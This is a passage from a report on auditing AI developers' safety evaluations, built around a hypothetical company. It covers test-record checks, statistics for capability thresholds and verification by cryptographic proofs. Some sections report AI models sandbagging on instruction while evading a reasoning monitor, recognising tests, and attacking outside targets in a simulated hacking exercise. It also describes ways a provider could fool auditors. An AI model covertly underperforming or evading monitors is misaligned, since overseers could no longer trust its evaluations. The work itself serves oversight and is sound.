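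Some tests never appear in the scheduler as separate jobs. If Larkfield's employees can query the new model through an internal service, someone could run the 100 tasks there, and the requests would mix with everyone else's. The auditor should ask which staff accounts had access to both the model and the task files, and when each account opened the files. The auditor can also search the service's request logs for distinctive phrases from the tasks.

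Brundage and colleagues call the systematic version of this "compute accounting". The records they list include training runs, hardware set-ups and comparisons of declared and logged computing use. They warn that compute accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about computing use on trust. Their example conclusion for AAL-3 covers only undisclosed runs above an agreed size, and a test of 400 chip-hours would almost certainly fall below it. They expect auditors to catch small hidden jobs only at AAL-4, which they considered infeasible in January.

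An AAL-2 auditor with good computing records could still find a run that Larkfield forgot or hoped nobody would ask about. If Larkfield also falsified the scheduler's records, the auditor would probably miss the run. Requiring Larkfield to number each full run in the register before starting it would help, because the auditor could then treat any unnumbered run as a breach, whatever its score.

### What the decision-makers knew

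A genuine score doesn't show that the company based its release decision on it. Larkfield's chief security officer signed the release, so the auditor needs the briefing papers the officer had when signing. If they mentioned a score of 53 from an earlier run, the auditor has found a run missing from the test records. If they mentioned no score, the signature is very weak evidence that the officer considered the test results.

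Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's possible sources by how closely they reflect what happens in the company, and rate how confidential each one is. Organisation charts and signed statements by managers are the easiest to share, but they mainly show who was supposed to approve the release. Approval emails, request tickets and interviews are rated medium for confidentiality, while system logs, test results and staff message threads are rated high. Most of the evidence that would settle what actually happened is therefore the kind developers are least willing to hand over.

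Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down. The auditor should separately ask the engineer who ran the test, the person who allocates chips and the chief security officer the same questions, such as how many times the full test ran and who saw the first score. The interviews should preferably take place on the same day, before the three can compare answers. If the engineer remembers three runs and the officer has heard of only one, the auditor should investigate that discrepancy next.

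Homewood and colleagues mention that staff may withhold information because they fear retaliation, worry about breaking confidentiality agreements, or believe that speaking up won't change anything. Staff may also stay silent because they share in the company's gains from releasing a model, and the paper cites research in which groups behaved dishonestly when their members stood to gain together. Employees who expect a reviewer to read their messages may also move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

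The remedies that Homewood and colleagues suggest include anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protection and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. But anonymity is hard to provide in a small team. If only three people ran the cyber test, their manager could easily guess who had told the auditor about the first two runs. Another suggestion, paying bonuses for compliance, could give staff one more reason to hide a breach.

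### Whether customers get the model that was tested

An auditor can verify every test record and still be wrong about the product. Brundage and colleagues call changes around a model that make earlier results out of date "configuration drift". For example, the company may have given the same model a new tool, relaxed a filter or changed its standing instructions. They also warn that a company has many versions of its models, so the auditor might examine a well-protected flagship while a version customised for one client has weaker safeguards.

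What has to match depends on the test. Larkfield is right to measure hacking ability with the filters switched off, since it wants to know the most the model can do. For that test, the auditor compares the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. While the auditor watches, Larkfield can calculate a fingerprint of the tested file and of the file that serves customers, and the two fingerprints should be the same.

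For the safeguard test, the whole configuration tested has to match that of the released product. Suppose the model carries out fewer than 1% of harmful requests with its filters on a strict setting. If Larkfield loosens the filters a week after release because customers complain about refusals, the result no longer applies to the product.

A developer could also deliberately show the auditor a favourable configuration, for instance by applying stricter filters to the auditor's account. The auditor can check for this by opening ordinary customer accounts that Larkfield can't connect to the audit, sending the same prompts through both kinds of account and comparing the answers. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to develop statistical signatures, which are patterns in a model's output that help auditors tell whether two systems run the same model.

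Research on a related problem shows how difficult this can be. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines ways to catch companies that advertise one model through an API (the interface that software uses to query a model) and secretly serve another. A dishonest provider might substitute the other model for only a random share of requests, or serve the advertised model whenever a request looks like a test. Customers worry about getting a cheaper model, but the same tricks would work for showing an auditor a safer one.

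*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with random substitution. If 5% of requests go to a different model, a batch of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one substituted answer. But as with an altered log, the auditor can't recognise that answer by reading it, and has to find a slight statistical shift across the whole batch.

Honest providers can also run the same model in different ways, so an auditor who compares the product with a single reference copy may mistake an ordinary technical choice for a substitution. Larkfield should list its permitted configurations before the comparison starts. The method in *API-TAIL* also requires the weights of the advertised model, which only the developer has for a private model like Larkfield's.

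Checks that rely only on a model's answers are often easy to evade, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026). Models from the same family can behave very similarly, and a provider can disguise the remaining differences by changing the prompt or editing the output. Many stronger methods need an honest provider, a record of the model's calculations or access to its internals. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the model it ran, would depend less on the provider's honesty.

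### The security objection

Developers have good reasons to resist this much access. An attacker can learn what works from a log of a successful break-in, and a thief who steals the weights can run the model without any safeguards. Even ordinary queries carry some risk, because people have used them to copy a model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need, and to show beforehand that they can protect it. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though the count isn't limited to reviewers.

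Other industries have ways of reducing the risk. Auditors can read sensitive files at the company, with an escort and on company devices, while the system records every file they open. The company can vet auditors as it vets new employees, and divide the work so that no auditor sees both the attack logs and the details of the security systems. In mergers, "clean teams" already study a rival's secrets and stay out of any decision where those secrets would create a conflict of interest.

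These arrangements suit most of the checks on Larkfield's records, because the auditor can do them by reading the logs, tickets and job lists, without a copy of the weights. The objection applies much more strongly to handing over a model than to opening the scheduler's records, which contain little an attacker could use.

Logging the auditor's access also shows the company what the auditor is looking at. If the test team learns on Monday that the auditor has opened the job list for May, it can agree on a story before Wednesday's interviews. Security staff who had no part in the tests or the release should keep the access log and look at it only if they suspect a leak. The auditor should also be able to search the full archive, because a guide who opens the files for the auditor controls which evidence the auditor sees.

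Some checks require access to a model's internals, and an experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) suggests which ones. The researchers varied how much of a model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make and how large a program the auditor could use for the analysis. In one task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the internals was decisive for catching this, and the layers nearest the input helped most. For measuring whether a model treated two groups equally, extra queries and computing mattered more than access.

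For some purposes, a developer might therefore offer the auditor more queries instead of access to the model's internals, but that would be a poor substitute if the auditor suspects manipulated answers. The evidence is limited because the manipulation test used 1,500 small classifiers and no large language models. Goyal and colleagues didn't test access to logs or computing records, though they say their method could be extended to logs.

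In practice, auditors may get far less access than this. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face incident but could not query the main model involved.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, may be the best way to catch missing runs. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises them access "comparable to an employee's", including the chance to watch models develop during training and to speak directly to staff. An evaluator who sat near Larkfield's test team in May would have a fair chance of hearing about all three runs. But Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it. Access comparable to an ordinary employee's also may not include another team's job records.

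If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as auditors do in other fields. A company with a good reason may deserve more sympathy, but the auditor still lacks the evidence. If Larkfield withholds the scheduler's records, the auditor can confirm that the run which scored 46 took place, but not that it was the only one.

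## Deciding whether the results meet the threshold

Suppose the auditor accepts Larkfield's records after one correction, to a task the company had wrongly marked as solved. The model has now solved 45 of the 100 tasks, and the cut-off is 50%. People who agree on this score can still disagree about whether it is low enough, because a score on 100 tasks depends partly on luck and the model may be able to do more than the testers got it to do.

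### A score close to the cut-off

If the cut-off applies only to these 100 tasks, attempted once each, the model passed. But Larkfield set the cut-off to judge whether the model can break into well-defended networks in general, so the 100 tasks are a sample, and 45% is an estimate of the model's success rate on tasks of the same kind.

The auditor can put a range around the estimate. A common choice for success rates is the 95% Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected one. If the true rate is p and there are n tasks, the standard deviation of the score is

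√(p(1 − p)/n).

If the true rate is 50%, the standard deviation of a score on 100 tasks is 5 percentage points. A score of 45% is only one standard deviation below 50%, and its 95% confidence interval, about 36% to 55%, includes 50%.

The model therefore passes if the rule uses only the score, and fails if the rule requires the upper end of the interval to be below 50%. If the model fails, Larkfield has to add the extra safeguards. Larkfield could have written either rule, and the table shows how often each would give the wrong result.

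| Rule | Highest passing score | Chance that a model with a true rate of 50% passes | Chance that a model with a true rate of 40% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 50% | 49 | 46% | 3% |
| One-sided 95% upper bound below 50% | 41 | 4% | 38% |
| Whole two-sided 95% interval below 50% | 40 | 3% | 46% |

If the decision depends only on the score, a model exactly at the danger level will go without safeguards nearly half the time. The strictest rule will require safeguards nearly half the time even for a model well below that level. Larkfield can't use statistics to determine which mistake is worse, because that depends on how much harm a successful attack would do and what the safeguards cost. It has to make that judgment when it writes the decision rule, before it knows the score and might be tempted to choose a rule that justifies it.

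Larkfield didn't choose a rule, so the auditor shouldn't choose one for it. The fair finding is that the score was below the cut-off, that the test could not exclude a true rate above it, and that the framework didn't specify which of these mattered. More tasks would have helped. If the model had solved 180 out of 400, also 45%, the upper end of the interval would have been 49.9%, and the model would have passed under all three rules.

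OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released on 3 September, contains a real case that is almost as close. One of OpenAI's four tests for the High biology threshold has 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures. The cut-off is 54%, the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile of a group of 19. Astra scored 45.37% after OpenAI counted the model's refusals as correct.

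If the auditor treats this as 49 correct answers out of 108, the two-sided interval ends at 54.8%, just above the cut-off, and the one-sided bound is 53.3%, just below it. OpenAI simply reported that Astra scored below the threshold. This result did not affect Astra's classification, because Astra exceeded the cut-offs on the other three tests and OpenAI treated it as High anyway. The cut-off is also imprecise, since a different group of 19 scientists might have set it several points higher or lower.

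### How many clean trials a safeguard test needs

Larkfield's standard for safeguards, harmful compliance below 1% at 95% confidence, is better written, and the number of trials follows from it. If the model carries out a share p of harmful requests, the chance that it carries out none of n requests is (1 − p)^n. Larkfield wants this chance to be at most 5% when p is 1%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

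For a rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the test needs 299 requests with no failures. For a rate of 0.1%, it needs 2,995 with no failures. The number of requests needed is about three divided by the rate, so showing that a model is ten times safer takes about ten times as many.

If the plan allows one failure, Larkfield has to add the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

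For a rate of 1%, this gives 473 requests. The longer test is just as strict with a bad model but somewhat more likely to pass a good one. A model that carries out 0.5% of harmful requests, half of what the standard permits, would pass the 299-request test, which allows no failures, about 22% of the time. It would pass the 473-request test, which allows one failure, about 32% of the time. Larkfield would need about 900 requests, with four failures allowed, to give that model an even chance of passing. A developer that runs the shortest permissible test may therefore fail even if its safeguards are good enough.

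These numbers assume that the trials are independent and that they represent the requests the model will face after release. Both assumptions often fail.

Testers usually write prompts in families, by varying a template, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by

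1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how alike the responses within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If Larkfield's 299 prompts come in families of about 25 and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4 and the test is worth roughly 88 independent prompts. It would take more than 1,000 such prompts to do the work of 299. The correction is approximate, but the auditor can ask for the list of templates and see at once whether the problem is serious.

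The auditor also has to check what counts as one trial. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. The company tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each (1,640 in all), and reported that four prompts had produced at least one harmful response. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters, but an auditor can't calculate it because the company didn't report how many responses were harmful.

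Unrepresentative trials are harder to correct for, because no formula converts a failure rate on test prompts into the rate on different prompts. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

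Two tests of Astra show how much the setting can affect its behaviour. In a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, models faced extremely hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking a planted system outside their assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute ran a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. An auditor who had seen only the first result might have expected almost no attacks in the second test.

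A further problem is that attackers don't choose their requests at random. An attacker who finds wording that defeats Larkfield's filters will use it every time, so the 1% rate from the test won't predict how often the attacks succeed.

### When a clean result is weak evidence

A developer that passes a test at 95% confidence has not shown that its model is 95% likely to be safe. The figure describes how rarely the test would clear a model at the limit. To find out how much a clean result should change anyone's mind, Kaur compares two possibilities, that the model has an unacceptable harm rate and that it has a lower, acceptable one. The ratio of the chances of a clean result under the two is

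[(1 − unacceptable rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n.

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the most that any single result could change the odds within the testing budget. For a claim of safety based on a fixed set of prompts, the ceiling is the change produced by a clean result on every prompt the budget allows.

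Suppose someone initially thinks a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, then tests it on 520 prompts and finds no harmful responses. If unsafe means a harm rate of 1% and safe means 0.5%, this result lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it lowers the probability only to about 44%, because even a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce this result 59% of the time.

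Below some harm rate, a clean result stops being useful evidence at any affordable size of test. Kaur's approximate formula for this boundary is

−ln(τ) / (N(1 − r)),

where N is the largest number of prompts the developer can run, r is the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one, and τ is the factor by which the result has to reduce the odds. With 100,000 prompts, and asking only that the odds be halved, the boundary is about 0.0014%, or one harmful response in 72,000. For anything rarer, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the test and rely on other kinds of evidence.

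Larkfield's standard of 1% is well above that boundary, but its 299 clean trials are weaker evidence than they seem. They reduce the odds that the model's rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of 4.5, so someone who initially put the probability of 1% at 50% would lower it to 18%. Kaur suggests choosing the factor according to how bad each mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would want 915 clean trials for a standard of 1%, or 9,204 for 0.1%, comparing each with a model at half that rate.

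Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and the underlying bound dates from 1983. The conclusions depend on harm rates that Kaur assumes because published estimates are scarce. Nobody knows whether real requests for help with biological weapons fall below the boundary, so the argument doesn't show that testing for them is futile.

It also covers only tests made up of independent trials, and a skilled attacker who adapts to the model's answers can learn much more from a single attempt. Suppose a team's full attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. At a harm rate of 0.1%, matching that would take about 4,400 fixed prompts. If the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of safe ones, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and to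 measure real ones, a team has to try the same methods on a model already known to be unsafe. Developers often have such a model but, Kaur says, almost never report how well the methods work on it.

An auditor should therefore ask how often Larkfield's red team, the people it employs to attack its safeguards, defeats a deliberately weakened version of the filters. If the team can't defeat weak filters, its results provide little evidence about the strong ones. The auditor should also count each campaign as one trial, however many prompts the team sent.

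### Why a low score may understate ability

Apart from luck and sampling, Larkfield's score of 45 could be too low because the testers didn't get the model to perform as well as it can. Running more tasks in the same way would make the score more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can show that a model has an ability but can never show that it lacks one. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a security test. When another team gave the same model better software, it exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when allowed several. The model would have been below a 50% threshold in the first test and above it in the second.

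Their conclusion is less bleak for misuse than for a model acting on its own. To rule out misuse, testers need only be better at drawing out a model's abilities than the attackers they are worried about, even if they don't find everything it could do. Testers have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training and the ability to train a model further on the task. They lose these advantages if someone steals the weights, and a well-funded government might outdo them anyway. For a model that pursues its own aims, outdoing human attackers isn't enough, because the model may use abilities that no tester has found.

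Safety training can hide abilities too. In another of OpenAI's biology tests, with 60 multiple-choice questions and a cut-off of 80%, Astra answered 38 correctly (63.33%), which would have cleared the model. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score rose to 54 (90%), above the cut-off. This is an upper estimate, since the model would have got some of those questions wrong. But if the auditor instead leaves out the 16 questions that Astra refused or evaded, the score is 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the cut-off.

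High scores can also overstate a model's abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI then built a new test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

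### Models that recognise tests or underperform

Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. In tests for deception and sabotage, Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had three days for the work, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends).

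A model's ability to recognise a test matters most when the auditor wants to know how the model chooses to behave, as in Apollo's tests. A model that recognises a hacking exercise may still try its hardest to solve it. Recognising the test affects a capability score only if the model also holds back, which researchers call sandbagging.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could deliberately underperform by instructing it to. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, these instructions lowered its score from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI also had a monitor read the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When the instructions told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra failed on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's ordinary monitoring caught almost none. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried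 to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can lower its score, not that it tends to. But the drop is worth comparing with Larkfield's margin. A fall of 16 points would turn a true score of 61 into the 45 that Larkfield reported, and the auditor could no longer rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal it.

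Anthropic looked for the same problem in Claude Opus 4.6 by having another model search a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the company's report, objects that this method depends on a model admitting in its visible reasoning that it is holding back, and that models may stop admitting it just when it matters most. OpenAI's result with Astra makes that objection much stronger. Anthropic's sample did include a version of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, which an auditor can compare with the release version. If the helpful-only version scored much higher, safety training was probably hiding an ability, but if both scored the same, they might both be holding back.

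### What the auditor can ask for

The most useful document is the elicitation record, which lists every set-up the testers tried, with its tools, number of attempts, computing budget and score. An auditor should check whether scores were still rising when the testers stopped. If Larkfield's model solved 31 tasks with a small computing budget, 39 with a medium one and 45 with the largest, the auditor has no reason to think 45 is its limit. If it solved 44, 45 and 45, the case for that limit is stronger, although a new tool could still change the result.

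The auditor can also ask for extra training on similar tasks, which should raise the score of a model that was holding back. Barnett and Thiergart warn that this only works where people can supply good examples, so it wouldn't reveal a type of attack that no human knows. Another check is to tell the model to underperform and see whether Larkfield's own methods detect this. If they don't, the auditor should give no weight to the statement that Larkfield "found no signs of sandbagging".

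The developer still needs a safety margin, a gap between the score that triggers safeguards and the level it believes to be dangerous. Suppose outsiders with better tools raised the previous model's score by ten tasks in the six months after its release. If Larkfield expects the same again, it should require a true success rate below 40% today. For the whole 95% interval to be below 40%, the model could solve no more than 30 of the 100 tasks, so its actual score of 45 would be far too high.

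The ten tasks are a guess based on one earlier model, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that abilities don't always develop in a predictable order or at a steady rate. A written guess is still easier to audit than a general statement that testers considered possible improvement, because the auditor can compare the guess with what happened to the last model and ask Larkfield to increase it if it was too small.

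### OpenAI's Critical finding for Astra

When a threshold has no number, the auditor can't calculate whether a model met it, but can check the facts the developer relied on and whether those facts fit the threshold's wording. OpenAI's decision about Astra is a good example because the company reached a commercially inconvenient conclusion and published much of its evidence.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, based on a few days of evaluations and on expert assessments. After more tests, it stated its September finding in terms of the first of the Critical level's two conditions. A model meets that condition if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.

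OpenAI's most direct evidence comes from supervised attacks on a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra broke into the browser in 29 hours, but experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours. The experts oversaw safety and could not offer ideas.

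Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Whether this counts as "many" hardened critical systems depends on how one reads the word. Two published successes are few, and a developer that wanted to avoid the Critical level could have cited Irregular's findings and waited. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, which is to its credit, and an auditor has less reason to worry about a finding that brings stricter safeguards. But the same evidence will be a precedent for the next model. If OpenAI later decides that a model that breaks into one browser is not Critical, the auditor should ask OpenAI what changed since this decision.

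The auditor could run both attacks again on the official versions, confirm with the software makers that the flaws were previously unknown, and read every instruction the experts gave. Most importantly, they should ask how many targets Astra attacked without success. Two successes in two attempts would support the finding much better than two in forty, and "many" is hard to interpret without knowing the number of failures.

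The decision to release Astra rested on a different judgement, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that four outside red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak meeting its severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with attacks, and the company says it put mitigations in place. An auditor could rerun those jailbreaks and confirm the refusal rate. But no document gives a minimum acceptable rate, so the auditor could not confirm that 91.5% was enough, even after accounting for the other layers of protection.

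### Anthropic's comparisons between models

Anthropic has come to rely on comparisons with models it has already assessed. *Section 2*, an outsider's notes on its report for Mythos Preview, records that the model had reached the top of many of the tests, and that Anthropic now put less emphasis on determining whether thresholds had been crossed and more on overall risk. The notes list CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, as probably crossed.

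In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, Anthropic concluded overall that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. It used similar reasoning in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describing Opus 5 as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, but not the threshold for doubling the pace of AI research, partly because of how it compared with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

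This reasoning avoids repeating expensive studies, and it is sound if the older model was assessed properly and the newer one is no better at the dangerous task. But a model that is weaker overall could still be stronger in the one area that matters. Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol in most respects, yet when the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested both, Astra scored higher on one set of virology questions and six points lower on another biology test. The auditor should ask for the comparison test by test, and then trace it back to the last model that Anthropic assessed in full, because a weak assessment there would weaken every later conclusion based on it.

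An auditor can easily accept Anthropic's finding that a model has reached CB-1 and move on to checking whether the required safeguards were running. CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, is much harder to audit, because no score on a set of questions could establish that a model can replace a world-leading specialist. An auditor could check who judged the model's work, whether they knew which work came from the model, how many thought it matched a specialist's, and whether the company recorded their disagreements. If seven of ten experts said no and the company reported that "experts did not consider the threshold crossed", the auditor should publish the split.

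The research threshold looks more numerical because it requires progress at double an earlier record rate. To check that Opus 5 fell short, the auditor would need Anthropic's measure of progress, the period it chose as the record, the current rate, and the uncertainty in both rates. Suppose the record was 10 units a year, give or take 2, and the current rate is 17, give or take 3. The best estimate of the ratio is 1.7, but it would be 2.5 if the record was 8 and the current rate is 20. Anthropic could then truthfully say that it had not found a doubling, even though its figures didn't rule one out.

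## Cryptographic and hardware checks on the developer's evidence

The auditor needed Larkfield's logs, job records and staff to accept the company's score of 45, and everyone else has to take the auditor's word for what it learned from them. Methods from cryptography and chip design could let an outsider check such a score without seeing the model or the company's files. The outsider would still have to trust mathematics, software or a chip maker instead of the developer.

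### Logs that reveal tampering

The auditor's sample of test logs relied on an index of fingerprints that Larkfield created after the test, when the audit began. A tamper-evident log is created during the test and reveals any later change to the records.

A common design is the hash tree. Larkfield hashes each task's log as the task finishes. It then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. It sends the root to the auditor the same day. If the auditor later asks for the log of task 37, Larkfield sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, and the auditor recalculates the root. With n records, the auditor needs log₂ n hashes, rounded up, which is 7 for 100 records and 20 for a million. Twenty hashes take up 640 bytes, so the method adds almost no overhead and works for a model of any size.

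A matching root proves that the record hasn't changed since Larkfield sent the root, but someone could have falsified the record before hashing it. The test machine should therefore send each hash straight to an outside body as it writes the record, which leaves little time for editing. Whoever keeps the log could also show different roots to the auditor and to a regulator, so the two should compare the roots they received.

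A log is more useful if a checker can rerun what it records. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports on a meeting that the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted in May. It describes work on logging a model's inputs and outputs so that a checker can later rerun a selection of them. The main obstacle is that the same model can give different answers to the same input, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the total through rounding. One researcher presented a prototype that addresses this problem, but the checker still needs a copy of the weights, which developers are very reluctant to hand over.

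### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to verify test scores.

In their method, the developer first turns the model into a long list of equations that hold only if every step of the calculation is right. Proof systems of this kind work with whole numbers and can't divide directly. To prove that a divided by c, rounded down, is b, the developer has to supply a remainder r that satisfies

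a = b × c + r, with 0 ≤ r < c.

For example, 17 divided by 5 gives 3 because 17 = 3 × 5 + 2, and no other whole number could replace the 3.

The developer then runs the model on the test questions as usual and saves each question with its answer. For each pair, it produces a proof that a model whose weights have a particular hash gives that answer to that question. It publishes the proofs together so that anyone can check them and calculate the score. A developer that wants to keep the answers private can add a further proof that reveals only the total score.

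Checking is fast because the proof system encodes the equations as polynomials and tests these at a random point, instead of checking each equation separately. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so with N possible points, a false claim passes with probability at most d/N. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that draws such points from about 2^124 possibilities. Solberg puts its soundness error, roughly the chance that one attempt to cheat succeeds, at 2^−103.

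Producing the proof takes much longer. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove a single token from a language model with only 250,000 parameters (individual weights). At that rate, a 100-token answer would have taken more than three days on one machine. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that South and colleagues' software, EZKL, ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine while the test models were still very small.

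Anthropic published a much faster system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. It built the system with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The table compares FlashProve with Sable and two older systems. The figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The systems ran on different hardware, so the times show only rough orders of magnitude.

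| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 46 minutes | 0.7 MB | 3 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | One inference | 6.5 minutes | 0.2 MB | 2 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | Up to 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average | 19 MB | 17 seconds |
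| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 93 seconds | 141 MB | 19 seconds |

FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Cost therefore no longer rules out proofs for a short test on a model as small as Qwen2.5. If Larkfield's model were that size, the company could use Sable to prove its answers to all 299 harmful requests for about $19, in under eight hours on one GPU.

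The greater difficulty is that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and by default checks only the next token after them. That is enough for a multiple-choice question, but in Larkfield's hacking tasks the model issues long series of commands and reads the replies. Sable covers whole answers, in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. It also proves that any random choices came from a seed the developer didn't pick, so Larkfield couldn't generate several answers and keep the most harmless. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

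Both systems also prove the behaviour of a whole-number version of the model, while developers normally serve a version that uses floating-point arithmetic. FlashProve's version chose a different next token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, only about 3% of 50-token answers would match throughout, even at the lower rate. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary answers matched at every position. The effect on scores can be much smaller. Solberg's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. An auditor could accept that difference if a model scored well below its cut-off, but not if it scored only two points below.

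A hacking test has another weak point, because much of it happens outside the model. A proof can show that Larkfield's model produced a certain command after reading a certain reply from the target machine, but not that the reply was genuine. Larkfield could set the target to refuse every connection, and the proofs of the model's failed attempts would still be valid.

The checker also relies on the software. Anthropic and its collaborators proved FlashProve's security properties in Lean, a language for checking mathematics by computer, but they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. Song (2026) claims in *FlashProve-Next* to remove the restriction to whole-number arithmetic, which would let developers prove answers from ordinary serving. The main results are for models of up to 4 billion parameters, and part of the zero-knowledge argument remains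 open.

Auditors can also use a spot check that takes much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that the developer put the intermediate values of a calculation into a hash tree, then reveal the values along one path through the network. On the 7-billion-parameter model, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds, against 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. However, the checker sees some of the weights and can miss a change made outside the revealed path.

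### Proving how a model was trained

Larkfield could produce a valid proof for a model that it had trained to fail the test tasks. A proof of training could reveal this, because it links the weights to the data and procedure that produced them.

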